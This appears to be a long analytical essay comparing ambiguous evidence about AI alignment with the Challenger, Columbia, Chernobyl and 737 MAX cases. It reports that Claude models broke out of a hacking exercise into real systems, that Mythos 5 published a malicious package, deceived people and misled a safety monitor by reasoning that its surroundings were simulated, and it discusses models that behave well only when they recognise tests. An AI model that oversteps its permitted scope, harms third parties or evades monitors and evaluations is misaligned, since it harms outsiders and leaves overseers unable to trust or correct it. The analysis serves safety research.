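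This gap does not prove bias, because the fresh copies lacked the original context, in which the prompt had said there was no internet. That statement was a good reason to doubt a web page that looked real. Suppose the prompt made the odds 1,000 to 1 against a real connection, and each realistic output was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven outputs would outweigh the prompt if they were independent (3⁷ = 2,187), and Mythos 5 saw far more than seven. But they were not independent, because one very elaborate simulation could explain all of them. Mythos 5 adopted that explanation and never tested it systematically, even while it was looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is an unlikely step in a hacking exercise.

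Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero when it published the package, around its 1,400th. Signs that the internet was real kept accumulating during this time, so an honest observer should have become more doubtful that the environment was simulated. Later, after the system had condensed the model's history for the second time, the share rose back to about 40%. The model's answers seem to have depended heavily on how much of its own past activity was in its context.

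The apparent reader also affected the model's answers. They acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in response to ordinary follow-up questions and 27% of the time when the question described the answer as a private note. Anthropic did not consider this a large effect, and found that the wording of a question could change the answers considerably.

### Rerunning the incident with altered evidence

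The reruns are the strongest evidence against the July explanation. Researchers edited what Mythos 5 had just seen at chosen points in the transcript, restarted it from there, and compared what it did next. If it had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, it should have become more careful when that belief weakened.

When the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs of a real system led it to say the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it kept taking actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, with or without the added signs. In one rerun it wrote that it was looking at either the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was going ahead regardless.

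The researchers then inserted a line stating that the model had reached a live host on the public internet. Mythos 5 never continued with its original route after that, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. It held back when it was certain that a system was real, but not when this was only a serious possibility. This fits Anthropic's word "recklessness" better than malice or an innocent mistake.

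Reminding the model to stay within the exercise also worked, but only briefly. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder, and never without a reminder. Anthropic suspects the model was more likely to continue a course of action it had already followed.

The reruns began partway through the transcript, so the model may have been continuing bad behaviour already in it. In the longer reruns, another Claude model made up the responses, and AI graders classified the results. Because of these weaknesses, Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. One such comparison found that stronger signs that the situation was real changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did.

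### Readings of its internals

Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. One tool turned the model's internal activity at a given moment into a paragraph of English. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, that paragraph described the environment as real. A second tool found activity associated with words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparable text.

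Anthropic said these results only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements might not match its internal state. The first tool can give false readings, and some of its readings have a harmless interpretation. For instance, the tool described an answer as building a justification for continuing, which may simply reflect that the model was writing out an argument that it was in a simulation. Researchers could turn the 19% into a likelihood ratio only if they knew how often the tool gives the same reading when a model sincerely believes it is in a simulation. The case against the July explanation would be nearly as strong without the internal readings.

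The model's written reasoning also misled an automated monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, so it flagged about 1% of the actions. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. Anthropic's staff had relied on the same reasoning in July.

### How the three models differed

The reruns showed that each of the models had gone wrong in its own way:

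| Model | What it said about its target | What made little difference | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Proof of a long-established business | An operator's note forbidding access |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Further signs of a real system | A plain statement that the host was live |
| Research model | Simulated, until near the end | A neutral sentence added to its reasoning | A sentence in its reasoning saying the target was real |

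When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether its target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time, so a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation cannot explain what it did. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation, apparently because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the names matched. It hardly ever questioned this on its own, but when researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. When the site carried a notice saying that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading.

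The research model tried harder to find out where it was. It reasoned at length about whether the internet was real, ran tests, and reached the wrong answer. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from this reasoning pointed to a real system, while the model itself had judged that only 31% did. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted the bias when researchers pointed it out.

Anthropic's optimism in July had rested partly on this model's decision to stop. But that outcome may have been lucky, because when researchers reran the transcript from the moment the model recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is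 closer to the truth.

The exercise was partly to blame for this model's behaviour. When researchers gave it a way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its target was gone. An early version of Opus 4.6 also had no working way to give up. Anthropic discovered in August that this version had entered an outside system in January, after trying to give up with a command that did not work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. It never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, and Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the others, though it has not studied it as closely. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

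### Replications and what they can show

To find out whether newer models would behave the same way, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did clearly better at 31% and 33%, but some other models did better still, with rates of 22% for Opus 4.7 and 12% for Sonnet 5.

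Anthropic is unsure what these rates mean. An automated auditor ran the scenario and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often models face impossible tasks with unclear permissions in ordinary use. Whenever a model did serious harm, it had said it believed, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5.1's 33% might mean that the model would attack real systems if it wrongly decided they were fake, or that it spotted a fake and did nothing that could have hurt anyone.

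A separate incident makes the second interpretation harder to accept, at least for Mythos 5. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident for AISI using simulated replications. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, which an honest mistake would not explain. They found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators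 treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

This second investigation led to a new disagreement. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ on whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they were more aware of being evaluated.

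### What remained open

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training had not directly rewarded them. Many of the training tasks were simulations, so the models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they were unsure.

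The most informative clue was Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 before release. One had been trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic released the other, which employees found much more usable but which scored slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so informed people could reasonably have put it down to chance at the time. Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

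Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They had found milder cases, including a model that convinced itself to fix prices in a simulated business. But Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave conflicting signs of whether it was real or simulated. It has since added a test of this kind.

Even with all the results, Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the results meant and about what it is for a model to hold a belief. Both explanations of the July incidents also came from Anthropic, which made the models. The second is somewhat more credible because it is less flattering to the company, but an outside check would be better. METR agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who could share confidential information. It does not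 appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues was separate from METR's investigation.

More investigation made the evidence much less ambiguous, and some of that investigation could have happened sooner. Transcripts of the intrusions had existed since January, but Anthropic did not start looking for such cases until 23 July. NASA similarly had launch temperatures and damage records that it had not put together. It is harder to see how the reruns could have been done earlier, because researchers needed a real incident to know which moment to return to and which belief to change. By the time Anthropic published the results, outsiders' systems had run the malicious package, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Mythos 5.1, had been out for eight days.

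## Is AI evidence really more ambiguous, or do past disasters only look clear in hindsight?

People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Readers today know that *Challenger* broke apart, but nobody knows how partly aligned AI will turn out, so this bias affects only one side of the comparison. It explains a good part of why AI evidence seems more ambiguous, but some of the engineering evidence was clear before anyone knew the outcome, and AI evidence has a weakness that physical evidence mostly lacks.

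### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003) reprints the 1975 paper that reported the standard experiments. In the first experiment, students in Israel read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the fighting between British troops and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a sentence that presented a different outcome as the real one, so three of these groups received a false report.

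Fischhoff ran this procedure six times, using four events, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one run, students who had read no outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance. Those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%, although the question asked only how likely the description made it.

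Fischhoff also expressed the effect as a likelihood ratio. Learning that an outcome had occurred changed the odds people gave it by a factor of 1.96 on average, and by up to 3.5. The factor tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand, as most disasters do.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the Gurkha text said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. A memo about O-rings could likewise seem more important to people who know about the disaster that followed.

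The students could not correct for the effect when Fischhoff asked them to. In a second experiment, 80 students saw an outcome and tried to answer as if they had not, but the average rise was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed how people who did not know the outcome had answered, and knowing it raised the guesses by 8.7 points. Accident investigators have a similar task when they judge what engineers should have seen.

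The size of hindsight bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication with 890 participants and two that failed. But the evidence for the bias goes well beyond the one paper these studies tried to replicate. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reports that more than 800 papers discuss it, in fields from medical diagnosis to auditing.

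Sometimes the bias runs the other way. Verplanken and Pieters (1988), in *Individual differences in reverse Hindsight bias*, asked 212 people how likely nuclear power was to cause many casualties in the Netherlands, two months before the Chernobyl explosion and again five months after it. Looking back, people gave lower probabilities than they had before the accident. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who felt in control of events tend to say they could not have seen a bad result coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it all along. The managers who approved *Challenger*'s launch may therefore have remembered the warnings as less clear than they were, while people reading about the launch now are likely to see them as clearer than they were.

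### What survives hindsight

Roese and Vohs found that hindsight bias is stronger when an outcome has a simple causal explanation, and the explanation for the O-ring failure, that cold rubber leaks, is very simple. They think the most reliable remedy is to explain how things could have turned out differently.

Even given the full flight record, *Challenger* was more likely to land safely than not. If it had, historians would have little reason to study the teleconference.

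Business schools have tested how people read the O-ring data without knowing the outcome. The Living Library's *When Graphs Are a Matter of Life and Death* describes a case study that disguises the data as a motor racing problem. Students use a graph of the temperatures at which a team's engine gaskets broke to decide whether it should race on an unusually cold day. Most groups find the link between temperature and breakage inconclusive. Like the graph at the teleconference, theirs is flawed because it leaves out the occasions when nothing broke. The students' difficulty is good evidence that the engineers' case looked weak on the night, but we can infer little from it about how the complete record would have looked.

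Evidence about AI could also look clear in hindsight. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster in 2028 by attacking real computers that it has talked itself into treating as simulated. Investigators would look back at the Mythos 5 intrusion of 2026, and the reasoning the model wrote at the time might seem as plain a warning as the soot on an O-ring does now.

Hindsight cannot explain documents written before the disasters. The Kurchatov Institute's letter about the control rods dates from 1983. In December 2018, before the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA forecast about 15 more crashes. The damage to O-rings on cold flights was also on record before the Challenger launch. But hindsight can affect which documents people quote. Other RBMK reactors ran with the same rods and did not explode, and few people would study an unanswered letter about a plant where nothing went wrong.

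The clearest evidence before these disasters was that a fault existed. Physicists had measured the rod effect, and the two angle-of-attack sensors could not both have been right. The chance that a fault would lead to disaster was much less clear. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call the step from the earlier flights to a launch at 31°F an "enormous extrapolation". They think the usual statistical models are unsuited to it and propose a method that combines the data with expert judgement, which means that even for a rubber seal, the most important estimate depended partly on opinion.

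### The evidence side by side

The table compares the evidence as it stood at the time, using the five sources of ambiguity:

| Source of ambiguity | O-rings | Reactor | Angle of attack | AI alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce or noisy data | No flights below 53°F | Rod effect measured, but not its worst size | Few tests of how fast pilots react | Many test runs, few serious incidents |
| Disputed path to harm | Little dispute about what a leak could do | Known, but thought unlikely to arise | Known, but pilots expected to intervene | Wide dispute |
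| No agreed threshold | Acceptable damage kept growing | Limits set, but not for this danger | Guideline for failures, but not for the wait for a fix | No shared standard |
| Unreliable measure | Soot and erosion were indirect signs | Rod reserve slow to calculate | One bad sensor, with a second to check it | No direct measure of aims |
| Test awareness | None | None | Simulator pilots expect trouble | Common, with effects in both directions |

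In all four cases, nobody had a settled rule for how much risk to accept while the evidence was incomplete, so this kind of ambiguity is not unique to AI.

The 737 MAX case also had a mild form of test awareness, since pilots who expect faults in a simulator may react faster than they would on an ordinary flight. Engineers can guess the direction of this error and allow for it by assuming slower reactions, but with AI the error can go in either direction.

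### Where AI evidence is better

AI researchers can collect far more data than NASA could. Even if every shuttle flight had carried an 11% risk of disaster, NASA would have had about a 6% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. A developer can run the same model 3,000 times. If the model failed once in every thousand runs, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 5%, so 3,000 clean runs can rule out much smaller failure rates than 24 safe flights could. The runs cover only the situations tested, but NASA's flights had the same limitation.

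Researchers can also rerun an AI incident with only one detail changed. Nobody could relaunch *Challenger* at 60°F with the same joints, putty and leak check, but Anthropic did something equivalent when it reran the Claude intrusions with altered evidence. Aircraft and reactor investigators have simulators, but their accuracy depends on how well the designers understood the machine. AI researchers can experiment on an exact copy of the model, even if the surroundings are artificial.

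A third advantage is that a model often writes out its reasoning. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, argued in a personal post that oversight is fairly decent for now because people can usually catch AIs that deliberately do bad things, for instance by reading their chains of thought or because the AIs admit it. But Taylor also warned that researchers may be working in easy conditions compared with what is coming. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than expected.

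### What twenty clean tests show

The number of tests matters less if a model can recognise them. A worked example shows why. All the inputs are invented.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned. Developers run 20 tests, each with a 30% chance of exposing the problem if it exists. The tests are independent and never raise a false alarm, so an aligned model always passes. If the model passes all 20, the chance that it is misaligned is:

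p × c ÷ (p × c + 1 − p)

Here *p* is the prior chance of misalignment, 0.1, and *c* is the chance that a misaligned model passes every test. The calculation has three steps:

1. A misaligned model passes one test with probability 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.
2. It passes all 20 with probability 0.7²⁰, so c is about 0.0008.
3. The updated chance is 0.1 × 0.0008 ÷ (0.1 × 0.0008 + 0.9), or about 0.009%.

This is about 1 in 11,000, which most people would find very reassuring.

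Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a misaligned model recognises every test and behaves well throughout. If it does not recognise them, each test still has a 30% chance of exposing it. The tests are no longer independent, because one fact about the model can spoil all of them. The chance that a misaligned model passes all 20 becomes:

c = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.5004

The updated chance of misalignment is then 0.1 × 0.5004 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5004 + 0.9), or about 5.3%, so the same clean results only roughly halve the original 10%.

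More tests of the same kind hardly help:

| Clean tests | Chance of misalignment if the model cannot recognise tests | With a 50% chance that a misaligned model recognises them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 0.31% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 0.009% | 5.27% |
| Unlimited | Approaches 0 | Approaches 5.26% |

As the number of tests grows, 0.7 raised to that number approaches zero, but the 0.5 remains, so the estimate cannot fall below 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.26%. Even if the chance of complete recognition were only 1%, the minimum would be about 1 in 900, over 12 times the risk in the first calculation.

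*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes the general problem. Two explanations of a model are indistinguishable under a set of tests if they predict the same probabilities for every possible result, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. In the example, "aligned" and "misaligned but recognises every test" are two such explanations, so the odds between them stay at 90 to 5 however many tests the developers run.

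To show that such a model was possible, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model with ordinary fine-tuning. It complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently when the signal was only implicit. The limit applies when a model can detect a difference between tests and real use and change its behaviour in response. A model that has become too attuned to the style of test questions could produce the same results without intending to deceive anyone.

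One way to lower the floor is to remove the clues that a model is being tested. Models may recognise hand-written prompts as tests, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. OpenAI has tried deployment simulation, which reuses the openings of real conversations and checks how a new model continues them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that this gave useful estimates of misbehaviour after release. The rate of test awareness in the simulations was also much closer to the rate in real use than the rate in traditional tests was.

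Suppose that half of the misaligned models that recognise every hand-written test fail to recognise simulated conversations. If each simulation is as good as a hand-written test at exposing a model that doesn't recognise it, twenty clean results would cut the estimate from 5.3% to about 2.7%. But simulations based on current use mainly cover misbehaviour that is common in that use, so they could miss a model that misbehaves only in rare situations. Simulated tools are also still hard to make realistic, which matters most for models that act on their own.

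### What one alarming result shows

In the example above, one failed test would prove that the model was misaligned, because the test had no false alarms. Real tests usually have some. Suppose 60% of seriously misaligned models would fail a particular staged test, but so would 30% of models without a serious problem. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 30 = 2. If the prior chance of serious misalignment is 10%, a failure doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the chance to 2 ÷ 11, or about 18%.

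Somebody who was worried before the test should now be nearly twice as worried, but there is still an 82% chance that the model has no serious problem. Two experts who agreed about the test but started with 1% and 30% estimates of a serious problem would end at about 2% and 46%. The ratio is close to the average of 1.96 in Fischhoff's first experiment. Knowing that a disaster happened could therefore raise its apparent likelihood about as much as a real warning of this strength would have.

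Five independent failures of this kind would raise a 10% chance to about 78%. But if all five tests used the same kind of suggestive story, a harmless model that failed one might well fail the rest, so the five failures together could be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

### Degree or kind

AI and engineering evidence differ mostly in degree. AI researchers often have more data than NASA had, and better experiments could increase that advantage. The path from a flaw to a catastrophe is more disputed for AI, but engineers also argued about whether the dangerous conditions would ever arise. Experiments with deliberately flawed models could narrow the dispute by showing how far a given flaw spreads.

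The lack of a direct measure of a model's aims looks more like a difference of kind. The 737 MAX had a second sensor that could have been used to check the first, but a second behaviour test can't check a model's aims in the same way. It only measures behaviour again, and the two tests can agree because both miss the same problem. Santos-Grueiro argues that getting past this limit would require evidence from inside the model or about its structure. If researchers learned to read a model's aims reliably from its internals, this would become a difference of degree too, but current tools are far from that.

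Test awareness is also a difference in kind, at least where a model changes its behaviour because it detects signs of a test. More realistic tests can reduce this problem, but more capable models may get better at detecting the signs that remain.

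## Does ambiguity make it easier to override people who object?

Ambiguity makes an objection easier to override when the objectors have to prove danger, but harder when the people who want to go ahead have to prove safety. Experiments and the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* suggest that unclear evidence also makes it easier for people to do what they already wanted. But organisations have overridden clear warnings too, and in August 2026 two AI companies paused some of their work before settling what their own warnings meant.

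### How doubt could favour going ahead

The simplest mechanism is the burden of proof, which can matter even when nobody is biased. Suppose an organisation agrees not to launch if the chance of disaster is above 10%, but its experts can only narrow the chance to a range. If objectors must show that the launch is dangerous, they have to show that the whole range is above 10%, whereas people who must show that it is safe have to show that the whole range is below 10%.

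| Experts' range for the chance of disaster | If objectors must show danger | If proposers must show safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2% | Launch | Launch |
| 5–20% | Launch | Stop |
| 15–20% | Stop | Stop |

The outcome depends on who has the burden of proof only in the middle row. That row resembles the *Challenger* decision, where Thiokol's engineers found that they had to prove the launch was unsafe. Greater ambiguity widens the range, so more decisions fall into the middle row.

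The other proposed mechanisms depend on how people treat evidence. If a finding has two reasonable readings, a manager under pressure to launch can choose the convenient one without feeling dishonest. A near miss can make a danger seem smaller. If nobody knows how to measure a threshold, people can change what the threshold means when a system gets close to it.

### Experiments on convenient doubt

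Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested the second idea in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). They asked students to choose between two ways of paying themselves and an anonymous partner. Option A paid the chooser $6 and the partner $1, and option B paid each $5. When students could see all the amounts, 14 of 19 (74%) gave up a dollar and chose B.

Other students could see only their own payments, which were still $6 for A and $5 for B. They knew there was an even chance that the partner's payments were swapped, which would make A better for both of them. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 14 of these 32 students did not click it. Among the 16 for whom A did hurt the partner, 10 (63%) chose A, compared with 26% when the consequences were visible from the start.

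The groups were small, but a gap that large in the expected direction would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Later research supports the finding, though with a smaller effect. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined the results of experiments of this type, which had 6,531 participants in total. About 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and the option to avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points.

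The students could have removed the doubt with one click, but many chose not to. An AI developer who wants to know a model's aims but has no way to measure them is in a different position. Boeing was closer to the students' position, since it could have tested more pilots after the slow reaction in its simulator. The experiment suggests that some ambiguity persists because it is useful to the people who could reduce it.

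Christopher Hsee's *Elastic Justification* (1996) examines uncertainty that people did not choose. Hsee studied decisions involving one factor that people should consider and another that tempted them but should not count. The tempting factor influenced decisions more when the legitimate one was vague than when it was precise.

A manager might want to release a product on Monday because a bonus depends on it, while the company's rule is to release whichever version has fewer serious faults. If testers estimate 30 faults per million uses for Monday's version and 20 for Friday's, choosing Monday's openly breaks the rule. If they estimate 10 to 50 for Monday's and 10 to 30 for Friday's, the manager can assume that the true rate for Monday's is at the low end. Friday's version still has the better midpoint, but the bonus can now influence the choice without the manager openly breaking the rule.

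Both studies concern individuals making small decisions, whereas reviews, rivals and regulators constrain a company. But being in a group can also make it easier to find excuses. In another of Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiments, the unfair split went ahead only if two people both chose it. About 65% of those deciding chose it, and each could tell themselves that the other person might prevent it.

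### How near misses reassure

In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and people in the space industry to judge a manager whose questionable decisions preceded a spacecraft mission. The decisions were the same in each version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Ratings of the lucky manager were much closer to those of the successful manager than to those of the manager whose mission failed.

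In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm, with a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure if the storm was severe. Some also read that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three quarters of them chose to drive, compared with about one in eight of the others. Both groups had the same figure for the danger, so Dillon and Tinsley attribute the difference to how risky the drive felt.

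Surviving a danger can be evidence that it is small. Suppose the rover had survived three storms and we doubted the 40% figure. A 40% risk gives a 22% chance of surviving all three, while a 5% risk gives an 86% chance, so the record favours the lower risk by about four to one. But if we have good independent grounds for the 40%, surviving three storms should barely change our minds. Near misses mislead people who give a short run of luck more weight than everything else they know.

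A developer that releases a partly aligned model and sees no serious harm faces the same problem. The model may be safe enough, or nobody may yet have put it in a situation where its flaw matters. In either case, people who objected to the release will seem to have been wrong, and the developer may give less weight to their next objection.

### The foam that hit Columbia

*Columbia* lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day, but the pictures were too poor to show whether it had caused damage. When the shuttle returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through a hole in its front edge, causing the shuttle to break up and killing all seven astronauts.

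Roberto and colleagues were right to call the strike an ambiguous threat. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its 2003 *Report*, found that foam had come loose on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. All of those shuttles had returned safely. A large piece had hit a booster three months earlier, and NASA had kept flying. If nearly every safe flight sheds foam, then foam loss has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as a warning sign. But this piece was unusually large, and engineers wanted to know what it had done.

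Engineers assessing the debris strike on the shuttle Columbia used a computer model called Crater, which predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. But Crater had been calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller than the piece that hit Columbia, and it had tended to overestimate damage in tests. The engineers therefore discounted the alarming result, though they could have discounted a reassuring one too.

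Military satellites or telescopes could have provided better evidence by photographing the wing. Engineers asked for the pictures, but managers cancelled the request after failing to find anyone who had a formal requirement for them. The Board found that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. They needed the pictures to do this, but could not get them without first showing that they were necessary.

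This looks like the unclicked button in the students' experiment, but the motives may have differed. Managers seem to have sincerely believed that foam was a maintenance problem. The head of the mission management team also told colleagues there was not much they could do about it during the flight. The Board concluded that NASA might have been able to send another shuttle to rescue the crew if it had learned of the damage early enough. NASA had not looked for a remedy because it had not recognised the danger, and it was less interested in investigating the foam strike because nothing seemed possible in response.

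Roberto and colleagues advise organisations to assume at first that an ambiguous threat may be real, and to investigate it with quick, inexpensive tests while there is still time to respond. In the case of *Columbia*, that would have meant taking the photographs without anyone first having to agree that the wing was broken.

### A threshold near two

A recent AI case involved a measure of how fast AI development was moving. Anthropic's safety policy treats a large enough acceleration in that development, caused by AI doing the research, as a warning that humans could lose their ability to oversee it. The threshold for that acceleration has changed over time.

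The October 2024 version of the policy gave two ways to reach the threshold. Either a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or effective training compute could grow as much in one year as it did in two average years between 2018 and early 2024. This measure of a model's training counts better methods as well as more computing power.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July is stricter about what counts. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that either a model must now be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress must run at twice its baseline speed, with automation plausibly explaining a substantial part of the doubling. The baseline takes account of the fastest extended period of progress Anthropic has seen without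 significant help from AI.

Some of the revision makes the threshold a better measure of the danger. A company could have met the 2024 speed test just by buying more computers, which would be little evidence that AI is taking over its research. But replacing an entry-level researcher is much easier than replacing the whole research staff, and a baseline that includes the fastest period is harder to double than an average one. An outsider can't easily tell how much of the revision corrected the threshold and how much relaxed it.

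By July 2026 Anthropic was close to the new threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was slightly below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2.

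METR read both versions and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In November it concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, but it still agreed that they posed a low catastrophic risk. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

No available measurement could have distinguished 1.97 from 2. Using a combined index of benchmark scores, METR estimated that progress after October 2025 was about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these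 capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

People with similar evidence therefore reached different verdicts within days of each other. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally, and relied on METR's figures for October, when progress may have been faster than in July. On 9 November, Anthropic published its view that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

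Some of the disagreement was due to concealment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) shows that with only the public models, one could argue that a single model had jumped ahead while the general pace stayed the same, but results from unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend. Even full access would not have settled the matter, since METR found several plausible interpretations of much of the redacted evidence.

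None of this amounts to an override. Nobody is known to have argued that Anthropic should stop because it had passed 2, and the company eventually declared the threshold met. The case shows only how much discretion a company would have if somebody did object. Mowshowitz expects AI labs to use that discretion to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it is technically below it.

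The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. A February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. One reason it gave was a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could not make a strong public case that the risk was high. Ambiguous evidence therefore helped weaken a rule that had put the burden on the developer.

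### Claims too vague to refute

An objector can show that a company is wrong only if the company has made a definite claim. In September 2026 Cotra argued that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI were too general and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. No company had made public claims covering all the important questions. People were discussing who should audit the companies' safety arguments, but Cotra thought those arguments did not yet contain enough to audit.

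A single cold test could refute the claim that a joint will seal at 31°F. The claim that a model's risk is low is harder to refute because it allows for some bad results, and without a number attached to "low", nobody can say how many would be too many. A company can accept every worrying incident a critic lists and still conclude that the risk is low.

Anthropic's February risk report gave little support for its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. The company relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. With only the report, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because later tests, and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated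 a field of research, supported it.

In their October review of a different risk, Jurkovic and colleagues similarly accepted Anthropic's rating but not much of its argument for it. Both reviews may have been right about the risks. But if the conclusion stands even when a reviewer finds the argument inadequate, the developer does not really carry the burden of proof.

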